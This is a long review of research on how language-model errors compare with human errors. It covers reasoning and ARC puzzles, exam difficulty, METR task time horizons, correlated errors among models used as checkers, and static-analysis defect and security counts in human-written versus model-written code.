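People chose the right answer only 71% of the time, and irrelevant details affected their accuracy. In a follow-up set of questions, 79% recognised that coffee on the table would get colder when someone turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% did when the question was about stew. People were also better at working out that a city to the north stays to the north when someone turns around than at working out the same thing about a painting. They weren't simply guessing. Studdiford and Lupyan later retested a second group on the questions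 each person had got wrong, and people tended to repeat their mistakes. Some wrote justifications for them.

Many models struggled with the same kinds of questions as people. The questions covered 11 topics in two formats, and across these 22 combinations the accuracy of gemma-4-12b, a small open model, correlated with people's at 0.89. The match on individual questions was only moderate. Gemma-4-12b answered 61% of the questions correctly, fewer than people did. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were much more accurate, at 90% and 87%, but their results matched people's less well. Studdiford and Lupyan attribute this to the best models avoiding mistakes that people often make.

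Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the resemblance inside the open models. Some attention heads, the components that move information between words, respond mainly to content, such as whether the object is a painting or a mountain. Others respond mainly to structure, such as whether it is to the north or the south. Disabling the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with people much more than disabling the others. The models' human-like mistakes therefore seem to come from sensitivity to irrelevant content. The researchers suspect that people's mistakes do too, although they could test this only through behaviour.

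Each question had two options, so a person and a model that both answered incorrectly necessarily chose the same wrong option. The study therefore shows which questions people and models get wrong, and on which topics, but it provides less evidence about the form of their mistakes than the grid puzzles do.

### Whether stronger models err more like people

LeGris and colleagues found that stronger models' errors were harder to tell from human ones, while Studdiford and Lupyan found that the most accurate models matched people less well. Much of this conflict probably comes from what they measured. LeGris and colleagues gave their classifiers only wrong answers and scored the classifiers on puzzles that both people and models had failed. Studdiford and Lupyan compared successes and failures across all questions, so the match worsens whenever a model is right where people are wrong.

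A simplified example shows how much a difference in accuracy can lower the correlation between a model's results and a person's. Suppose a typical person fails 29 of 100 questions. A strong model fails 10, all among the person's 29, and a weaker model fails 39, the same 29 and 10 others. These totals correspond to the accuracies of people, DeepSeek-R1 and gemma-4-12b, but the overlaps are invented. The person shares all of the strong model's errors and 74% of the weaker model's, yet the correlation with the person's results is 0.52 for the strong model and 0.80 for the weaker one. A lower correlation therefore doesn't settle whether the best models' remaining mistakes are ones people also make.

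Two other studies looked only at wrong answers, and both found a small increase in resemblance. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a theory of human reasoning that predicts particular fallacies. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, but about 60% of people say it does. According to the theory, people drop the alternative that seems less relevant to the new information.

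Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems on which a theory of human reasoning predicts a fallacy and gave them to 38 models. Models rated higher on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy (rank correlation 0.36). Higher-rated models didn't get more of these problems right, so making fewer errors can't explain the larger share. Reversing the order of the premises prevented many of the fallacies, as it often does in people. But the study compared the models' answers with the theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same problems, and the newest models dated from early 2025.

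*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' wrong answers with students' on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students. When a model with half a billion parameters was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 52% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters, picked the students' most common wrong answer up to 59% of the time. Even the smallest model's errors were therefore fairly similar to students' errors, and making the models over a hundred times larger increased the match by only a few percentage points.

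The choice of models may also contribute to the conflict. The two strongest configurations in the ARC study beat the average participant, but they used open models well behind the best ones. LeGris and colleagues note that the most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, which leaves few errors to compare with people's. Studdiford and Lupyan included a proprietary model as strong as GPT-5.2, and it was among the models that matched people less closely.

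How closely model errors resemble human ones also depends on the task. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models that process both images and text with children on a range of cognitive tests. On some tests, smaller models made errors like those of less able children. On vocabulary and on matrix reasoning, where the child completes a pattern, the match varied more from model to model. Results like these also depend on which people the models are compared with. Reviewers mostly know the mistakes of trained programmers and researchers, and a model's mistakes could differ from those even if they resemble an average online participant's.

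The evidence that more capable models make errors closer in kind to human ones is therefore modest. It consists of a classifier result based on few errors from the stronger models, a correlation of 0.36, and a gain of about seven percentage points on exam questions. In the table of ARC errors, resemblance even appears to peak at about human ability. The ARC results do support the claim that stronger models make more systematic errors, but such errors need not be more human-like.

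### Errors peculiar to models

Some errors have causes specific to how models work or receive a problem. The best-known example is sensitivity to how common a sequence of words is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that because language models learn to predict the next word in internet text, they should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. This should hold even for mechanical tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as forming an acronym.

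McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested this on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In one task, o1 decoded messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but o1's accuracy was 92% for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable.

Earlier models were also much worse at rare versions of common tasks, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order. This gap nearly disappeared with o1, but it came back when every word began with the same letter, which made the sorting harder. These results are two years old, and McCoy and colleagues suggested that letting a model run code might solve the problem. Today's agents can run code for a cipher or a sorting task, but not for most of the prose in a report, where a model might still replace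 an unusual but correct statement with a more familiar wrong one. Such an error would be hard to catch because the sentence would read more naturally than the correct version.

In Studdiford and Lupyan's data, people were also less accurate on questions with less predictable wording, but only by about one percentage point for each standard deviation in predictability.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three newer reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. With the grids presented as text, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles at its best setting, and people solved 73%. But the models' rules captured the idea behind the puzzle considerably less often than people's did.

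In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Only the models saw these arbitrary numbers, so a person looking at coloured shapes could hardly have made the same mistake. In another puzzle, which asked for the middle colour, Claude and Gemini used rules about how often each colour's number appeared and still got the right answer. A reviewer who saw only the answer would have no reason to object, although the same rules could fail on another grid.

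The input format explains part of this difference, and it may also affect the ARC comparison by LeGris and colleagues, whose models received the grids as numbers too. When Beger and colleagues gave the models images instead, accuracy fell sharply, to 29% at best. But in many cases the models still stated the intended rule and failed to apply it.

Models also apply rules inconsistently when the grids are text. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, again Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen3.5-27B had applied each puzzle's rule correctly to either every grid or none, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the puzzles.

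The inconsistency that Mondorf and colleagues found limits how far a reviewer can rely on spot checks. A reviewer who tries a model's method on two or three cases and finds them all correct would normally conclude that the author understood the method, but a model this inconsistent could still get the next case wrong. The researchers didn't test people on these puzzles, so their results don't show that people would be more consistent.

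## Whether models fail where people find things hard

Reviewers who can't read everything closely usually concentrate on the parts that look hard to get right. This works only if the author found the same parts hard. Suppose a report contains 100 factual statements, and a reviewer checks the 20 hardest and finds every error among them. If a human author makes ten errors, seven of them in those 20 statements, three get through. If a model makes only five errors but they are spread evenly across the report, the reviewer finds one and four get through, one more than with the human author.

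The outcome in this example depends on whether the model has the same *difficulty profile* as people, meaning how often it fails on each item of a set. The types of error don't affect it. Even if all 15 errors were wrong dates, which any fact-checker knows how to look for, the model's report would still come out worse. Researchers have compared difficulty profiles on exam questions, puzzles and programming tasks.

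### Measuring overlap beyond chance

Two solvers will sometimes fail on the same item by chance, and the more errors they make, the more often this happens. *Error consistency* measures how much their errors overlap beyond what chance would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare people with image-recognition networks. Both get most images right, and their shared successes reveal little about how either works, so the few errors are the most informative.

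Let p1 and p2 be the two accuracies, and c_obs the share of items on which the solvers either both succeed or both fail. If their errors were unrelated, the expected share would be:

c_exp = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means the solvers fail on exactly the same items. Negative values mean they tend to fail on different items.

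Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 questions right, a model gets 90 right, and on 70 questions they either both succeed or both fail. Then c_exp = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and κ = (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.12. Only one set of counts fits these numbers:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

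Five of the model's ten errors are on questions that the person also got wrong, compared with three expected by chance. The model got one in six of those 30 questions wrong, and one in 14 of the rest. The person's errors are therefore somewhat useful for predicting the model's, but a reviewer who checked only those 30 questions would miss half of the model's errors.

A gap in accuracy lowers κ, just as it lowers the correlations that Studdiford and Lupyan reported. If all ten of the model's errors fell among the person's 30, κ would still be only 0.41. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for image recognition, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and machines, and concludes that the two still behave quite differently. κ also measures only whether solvers get the same items wrong, not whether they give the same wrong answers.

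Low overlap can also help reviewers who read everything, although it hurts those who choose where to look. In the example, the person knew the right answer to five of the ten questions that the model got wrong, and would probably recognise those five errors on reading them. If the person had also got all ten wrong, a reviewer with the same knowledge would look in the right places but might not notice the errors.

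### Exam questions, puzzles and marking

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, with students on 4,183 exam questions. Tests with real students had already established how hard each question was. More than 300 medical students had answered each medical licensing question.

Li and colleagues tested whether models can predict what people find difficult by showing each model a question with its correct answer and asking how difficult it was. Separately, they had the models answer the questions, and counted a question as hard for models if many of the 21 failed it. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with difficulty for students, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

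| Exam | Difficulty as models predict it (average) | Difficulty from models' own failures | Questions hardest for students that at least 90% of models solve | Questions easiest for students that most models fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

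Both correlations are weak. On average, the models' failures match students about as well as the models' predictions do, although Li and colleagues describe the failures as an even worse match. That is true only in comparison with the models that were better at predicting, such as GPT-4.1, whose predictions had an average correlation of 0.44. GPT-5's predictions averaged only 0.34, even though it answered somewhat more questions correctly than GPT-4.1 (95% against 91% on average).

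The last two columns cover the hardest and easiest thirds of the questions. They show that models do well on many questions that students find hard, but there are almost no questions that students find easy and most models get wrong. This should reassure a reviewer who worries about absurd mistakes in simple passages. It is weaker evidence about any single model, because a question that one model in five gets wrong would not appear in the last column.

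The same figures allow a rough test of the reviewer's strategy. On the medical exam, the hardest third of questions for students included about 40% of the questions that more than a tenth of the models failed, compared with the 33% expected from a random third. The share was also about 40% for the Cambridge questions. A reviewer who concentrated on what students find hard would therefore have done only slightly better than one who picked questions at random.

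Asking the model which questions are hard wouldn't have helped much either. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model rated the missed question harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-5 the figure was 67%. The models saw the correct answers when they rated the questions, which may have made some questions look easier than they were, so this is a harsher test than asking a model how sure it is of its own answer.

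Human and model success rates are also only weakly correlated on the ARC grid puzzles. LeGris and colleagues compared success rates on 400 puzzles and found rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each of four model configurations. The configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four were the same model at different levels of effort, which must account for some of that agreement, but even the lowest correlation between configurations is well above the highest between people and a configuration. Yet the most common type of mistake was the same for people and models, so they can make the same type of mistake on different puzzles.

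A third comparison comes from marking, which is itself a form of review. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers to ten questions. Hardy treated a question as harder for people to mark if trained markers disagreed on it more often. This difficulty had no detectable relationship with how well models matched the human scores, and some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for models. Models did worse on reading questions than on science questions, possibly because marking reading depends more on working out what a child meant.

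Hardy's estimate rests on only ten questions, so a moderate relationship in either direction would fit the data. Disagreement between markers may also reflect a vague marking scheme more than the difficulty of the answer. The result is a reason not to assume that answers that are hard for people to mark are also hard for models, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated.

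### The time a task takes people

The best evidence that models fail more often on tasks people find hard comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from picking out a file in a second or two to projects of up to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, then had models attempt each task about eight times. The longer a task took people, the less often models succeeded. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

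Kwa and colleagues used this relationship to define a model's *time horizon*, the length of task on which it has an even chance of success. They fitted the following curve for each model, where t is the time the task takes people, h is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

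When t equals h, the probability is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They have since grown faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

METR's latest update, which added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, suggests that length is becoming a less complete measure of difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the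 evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gains have been largest where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, because developers can train models directly on such results.

This gives reviewers a different guide to likely errors than how long a task would take a person. A proof that would take a specialist weeks may be safe if a proof checker has accepted it, while a short paragraph about which experiment to run next may need close reading.

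Kwa and colleagues found signs of this in 2025. They scored the tasks for "messiness", counting features such as unclear goals, missing feedback and mistakes that can't be undone. Each additional feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points beyond what task length predicted. They chose the features partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the size of this effect may not carry over to later models.

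Some tasks didn't fit the pattern at all. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as quick for people but hard for models. Kwa and colleagues describe a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents. When they scrambled the file names and gave a vaguer prompt, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned the "AR report", while the file used the name "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. With the vaguer prompt, which left out the phrase, it searched more widely.

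A reviewer would have had little reason to suspect the easier version. A person who sees "ARA report" in a folder will usually guess that it is the report the prompt means, and will hardly notice making the guess. This is one case with a model from 2024, but it illustrates how an error can arise at a point that no human author would have found difficult.

### Whose difficulty counts

The relationship between human time and model success also depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave three models a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the code's maintainers did. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'.

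The simplest issue for the maintainers was writing short comments in ten Python files, which took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed about an hour and a half, and the models failed in all 30 attempts. Contractors often didn't know the tools or statistical methods the code used, while the models knew both but couldn't keep track of how the wider codebase fitted together.

These were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and current agents are far better at working in large codebases. But the finding matters for code review because the reviewer is usually a maintainer. A change that seems trivial to someone who has worked on a project for years may depend on knowledge that isn't written down. If agents still lack some of that knowledge, they will tend to make errors in places the reviewer considers easy. The reviewer would spot such an error on reading the line, so the main risk is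 that they skim past it.

### Why a broad trend is a poor guide within one document

The time a task takes people can predict model success well across all tasks but poorly among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length were all that mattered, it would have had a roughly even chance on each of these tasks, so other differences between them decided most of the outcomes.

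This is because one-second tasks and day-long tasks differ so much in length that their other differences hardly show, while tasks of similar length differ mostly in those other ways. A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that human completion times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 second to 30 hours, that they explain 83% of the variation in difficulty for models across that range, and that the unexplained variation is the same for short and long tasks.

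| Tasks compared | Correlation between human time and difficulty for models |
|---|---|
| 1 second to 30 hours | 0.91 |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 0.40 |
| 90 minutes to 3 hours | 0.13 |

The tenfold range in the middle row gives a correlation close to those for exam questions and puzzles, so the results of METR, Li and colleagues, and LeGris and colleagues may describe much the same situation. The match in numbers is partly a coincidence, because the studies compared different abilities on different tasks, but their results do not conflict.

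For some task lengths, the relationship is even weaker than this calculation suggests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a small step for a model, much smaller than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

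Many of a reviewer's choices fall within that flat stretch. A team lead deciding whether to give an agent an hour's work or a month's work can learn a lot from how long each would take a person. But someone deciding which of 12 functions in a pull request to read closely is usually comparing work that would take a programmer a few minutes each. Going by Fithian's results, the functions that would take longest are not much more likely to be wrong.

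METR also scores whole tasks as successes or failures by their final result, so its data don't show which line or sentence was wrong. An agent could fail a long task because of one slip in a routine step, and the length of the task would then predict that there was an error, but not where it was.

### Mistakes that models share

If human difficulty predicts model errors poorly, another model's errors might predict them better. Kwa and colleagues found that models' success rates across tasks correlated with each other at about 0.7. After they accounted for each model's general ability and how long each task takes people, a correlation of 0.38 remained. Models therefore share difficulties that human completion time doesn't capture.

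Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied these shared errors on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

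Models from the same company shared more errors, as expected. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong.

More recent studies find the same among stronger models:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
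|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | Leading models from different companies, judging which of two answers is better | Errors correlate at 0.42 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) | 15 leading models on two sets of questions | All 15 wrong on about 3% of questions |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 models on legal questions | Models that fail choose the same wrong option 87% of the time |
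| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions | Errors correlate at 0.77 |

Three per cent is far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, even with only one model from each company included. Some questions therefore seem to be hard for every model.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will all be marked as making the same error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a science question for which the key gives B but all four models tested chose D, and lists flawed questions among the possible explanations. A tempting wrong option could also attract both models and people. Most of these studies had no human participants, so they can't establish that models share more errors with each other than people do.

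*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares models with people by citing earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3. But those forecasters answered different questions from the models, and forecasting errors correlate partly because everyone gets surprising events wrong. The ARC puzzles allow a fairer comparison because people and models attempted the same ones. On those puzzles, the models' successes and failures agreed more with each other than with people's.

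### Using a second model as the checker

Review by several people relies on their mistakes being at least partly independent. When one model writes and another checks, shared errors reduce what the checker can find. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of items, and the checker objects whenever its own answer differs. For models of equal accuracy, the correlation between their errors is the same as κ, and the chance that both fail on an item is:

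P(both wrong) = 0.1² + κ × 0.1 × 0.9

If their errors were independent, the checker would share one in ten of the author's errors. At the correlation of 0.42 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, it would share nearly five in ten. The checker could still object to a shared error if it reached a different wrong answer, but the figures from Kim and colleagues suggest that it would often reach the same one.

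Adding checkers of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones, because their errors tend to be correlated. If n checkers have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.44 among six leading models, so the six are worth 6 / 3.2, or about 1.9. Approval from all six is therefore roughly as strong evidence as approval from two independent checkers.

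A less similar checker may do better. In the same study, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight models. If the two were equally accurate, an open-weight checker would share fewer than two in ten of a leading model's errors. But the open-weight models were less accurate, so they would also flag more correct work as wrong, and someone would have to separate those false alarms from real errors.

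Kim and colleagues graded models against the answers of a single judge model instead of the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the effect was often larger for models from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. A team that uses an older model to check a newer one could therefore end up changing work that was already right.

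These calculations assume that the checker works out its own answer and compares it with the one being checked. A checker that runs the code or opens the cited source relies less on prior knowledge, so a shared misconception is less likely to make it miss an error. A human reviewer has different blind spots and could catch errors that a model checker misses, but the evidence from exams and puzzles suggests that the reviewer would have to read even the passages that seem easy.

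Comparing answers from several models can still help a reviewer decide where to look, even if the majority answer is unreliable. In the study of Colombian law, the majority answer of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A reviewer who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would therefore have checked nearly all of the majority's errors. The list of questions would be long, because 15 models of uneven quality disagree often. Using only the strongest models would shorten the list, but those models would agree on more of their mistakes, which would then be left off it.

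## Defects counted in human-written and model-written code

Researchers who compare human and model code on a large scale usually count suspicious patterns, sort them by type and compare the totals, rather than mark the code right or wrong, because a programmer can write the same function correctly in many ways. This method tests whether people and models produce similar kinds of defects in code close to what reviewers see, but it mostly doesn't test whether the code works.

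### How researchers count defects

The largest comparisons start with functions that people wrote for open-source projects. Each function comes with a docstring, a short description of what it should do. The researchers give a model the docstring and the function's opening line and ask it to write the rest. They then run both versions through a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it and reports whatever matches its rules, such as an unused variable.

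Each programming language has its own analysers and rules, so comparing results across languages requires a common scheme. Many researchers have made up their own schemes, which makes their findings hard to compare. Two large studies by one team instead use *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (ODC), which sorts defects by the change needed to fix them. Chillarege and colleagues introduced it in 1992. Fixing an Assignment defect means setting a variable correctly. Fixing a Checking defect means adding or correcting a check, for example where the code ignores an error. Fixing an Algorithm defect means reworking the computation, such as a loop that stops too late. An Interface defect is a mismatch between a function and the code that uses it.

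The researchers assign each rule to a class by hand, and the classes are broader than their names suggest. For example, the Algorithm class includes a Java rule that flags functions with too many branches, even though such functions may work correctly.

### The same functions written by people and by models

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared 507,044 human functions in Python and Java with versions by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added 280,518 functions in C, with gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, replacing ChatGPT for that language. The second study reused the Python and Java data, so it doesn't independently confirm the first.

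The table shows what the analysers found. The rates per 1,000 lines are approximate and come from dividing the total findings by the number of functions times their average length.

| Language | Author | Functions with a finding | Findings per 1,000 lines | Most frequent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | People | 55% | 118 | Use of an object's internal parts |
| Python | ChatGPT | 39% | 95 | Unused parameter |
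| Python | DeepSeek | 61% | 198 | Unused parameter |
| Python | Qwen | 62% | 279 | Unused parameter |
| Java | People | 34% | 65 | Too many branches |
| Java | ChatGPT | 35% | 81 | Printing straight to the console |
| Java | DeepSeek | 70% | 144 | Field that could be constant |
| Java | Qwen | 27% | 81 | Unused parameter |
| C | People | 46% | 30 | Parameters that are easy to swap |
| C | gpt-oss | 42% | 47 | Parameters that are easy to swap |
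| C | DeepSeek | 49% | 141 | Unused parameter |
| C | Qwen | 46% | 68 | Parameters that are easy to swap |

The mix of defect types differed clearly between human-written and model-written code in Python and Java. In Python, more than half of the findings in human code were Interface defects, while Assignment defects were the most common class for all three models. In Java, nearly half of the findings in human code were Algorithm defects, while DeepSeek's were mostly problems with checking and class organisation. The C results were more alike, and the five most frequent findings were the same for humans, gpt-oss and Qwen.

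A few rules produce much of this pattern. One Python rule flags code that uses parts of an object marked as internal by the object's author. Programmers often break this rule on purpose, and it accounts for 47% of all findings in human-written Python. Human-written Python has more findings per line than ChatGPT's when the rule is included, but fewer when it is excluded, at about 62 per 1,000 lines compared with 92 for ChatGPT.

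Unused parameters are the most consistent difference. They made up 8% of the human findings in C, compared with 12% for gpt-oss, 22% for Qwen and 32% for DeepSeek. An unused parameter is harmless if the function never needed it, but it can also mean that the function ignores an input it was supposed to use. The analyser reports both cases the same way.

The models' functions were also about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think this is because the models left out code to handle errors and unusual cases. Missing code triggers few warnings, so a function that leaves out necessary code can appear to have few defects.

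The models and the human programmers also worked under different conditions. The models were given a description and one line of code, while the programmers knew the project. The human functions came from public projects, many of them popular, where other people had often reviewed, tested and maintained the code. The studies therefore compare models' first drafts with human code from which some errors had already been removed. This probably makes the human code look better by comparison. It may also distort the mix of error types, because reviewers would first remove the types they catch most easily.

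### Security weaknesses

Both studies checked security with Semgrep, an analyser that matches code against known insecure patterns, and sorted the findings by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of security weaknesses. In Java, 3% of human functions had at least one finding, compared with 6% of Qwen's, 8% of ChatGPT's and 20% of DeepSeek's. The gap was smaller in Python, with 5.6% for people and between 5.7% and 8% for the models. In C, the human figure was in the middle of the range.

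Human-written and model-written code had mostly the same types of weakness, but in very different proportions. The Python functions written by people contained 45 types, and those written by models contained 43 to 45. ChatGPT's Python functions had 13,419 findings of command injection, a flaw that can let an attacker run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human versions. About half of the findings in the human-written Python were missing checks for unusual conditions. In DeepSeek's Java, 62% of findings were either debugging code left in the program or sensitive information in log files.

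Semgrep reported 13,565 severe findings in the human C code, more than in any model's. There were 5,941 in gpt-oss's code and 6,580 in Qwen's. The findings in the human code were mainly buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Most of the difference in counts is due to the human code being longer. Per 1,000 lines, the rates were about 1.8 for the human code, 1.5 for gpt-oss and 1.9 for Qwen, while DeepSeek's was 5.8.

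### A newer model on the same test

All of these models are far behind today's best, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They used 600 functions, 200 in each language, drawn from those on which at least two of the older models had each produced three or more findings and shared a type of finding.

Most of the differences in ordinary defects disappeared. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. The analysers reported 933 defects in Claude's code and 947 in the human code, with a similar mix of ODC classes.

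Security findings were still more common in Claude's functions (30.2%) than in the human ones (22.7%). The gap was clearest in Python (28% against 15.5%) and was not statistically significant in Java. Claude's Python code had 26 command injection findings, compared with 8 in the human versions. The older models had the same weakness, so it may be a lasting difference between model and human code.

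The choice of functions may exaggerate the gap. The researchers picked functions that earlier models had done badly on, without selecting for unusually poor human versions, and models tend to share errors. On ordinary functions, Claude's code might be closer to human code in security.

### Whole changes to real projects

Reviewers usually see pull requests, not single functions. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) covers 470 pull requests from open-source projects, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. The AI-co-authored pull requests averaged 10.83 issues each, and the others averaged 6.45. No category of issue appeared only in the AI-co-authored group, and CodeRabbit concluded that people and AI make the same kinds of mistakes but that AI makes many of them more often.

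Model errors resemble human errors in kind only if the types of error also occur in similar proportions, and the results on this are mixed. The AI-written changes had 68% more issues overall than the human-written ones and 75% more logic and correctness issues, so logic errors made up about the same share of issues in both groups. Readability issues were more than three times as common in the AI-written changes, which nearly doubles their share. Gaps in error handling were almost twice as common, and excessive reading and writing of data was about eight times as common.

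CodeRabbit sells an AI review tool, which its report recommends to readers, and it sorted the issues with its own scheme. It couldn't confirm who wrote the "human" changes, so it assumed that people had written any change without signs of AI. Any AI changes mislabeled as human would tend to shrink the measured difference. If AI had written a fifth of the 150 "human" changes, with 10.83 issues each, the other four fifths would average about 5.4, and the true ratio would be 2.0 instead of 1.7. Counting issues per change could exaggerate the difference if the AI changes were longer, because longer changes have room for more issues whoever writes them.

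*Not All Agents Are Equal* avoids much of the uncertainty about authorship. This 2026 study compared 33,596 pull requests opened by five commercial agents with 4,027 opened by people in the same projects over the same period. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. The older models also varied widely, as in the Java security findings for DeepSeek and Qwen. Knowing which agent wrote a change may therefore help a reviewer more than knowing that AI wrote it.

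*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that change 0.33 times as often as its share of all changes would predict. The ratios for the agents OpenHands and Aider were 0.38 and 0.56. This is evidence against the view that agents generally introduce more bugs than people, but the ratios exclude bugs that agents fixed, and more than half of Claude Code's changes had descriptions that mentioned fixing bugs. Many of the human fixes may also date from before a project adopted agents, which would lower the ratios.

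*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them. The share of agents' pull requests containing such a change fell from quarter to quarter. The agents may have improved, or reviewers may have become better at checking their work. People have also had less time to find bugs in recent changes.

### Bug patterns said to be peculiar to models

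Static analysers miss many errors that make a program give the wrong result. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) instead studied 333 Python functions that had failed their tests, written by three early models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. They sorted the functions by hand into ten error patterns. Some functions fitted more than one pattern, so the shares below are of all labels, not of functions.

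| Pattern | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The code does a different task | 21% |
| Missing corner case | The code fails on unusual inputs | 15% |
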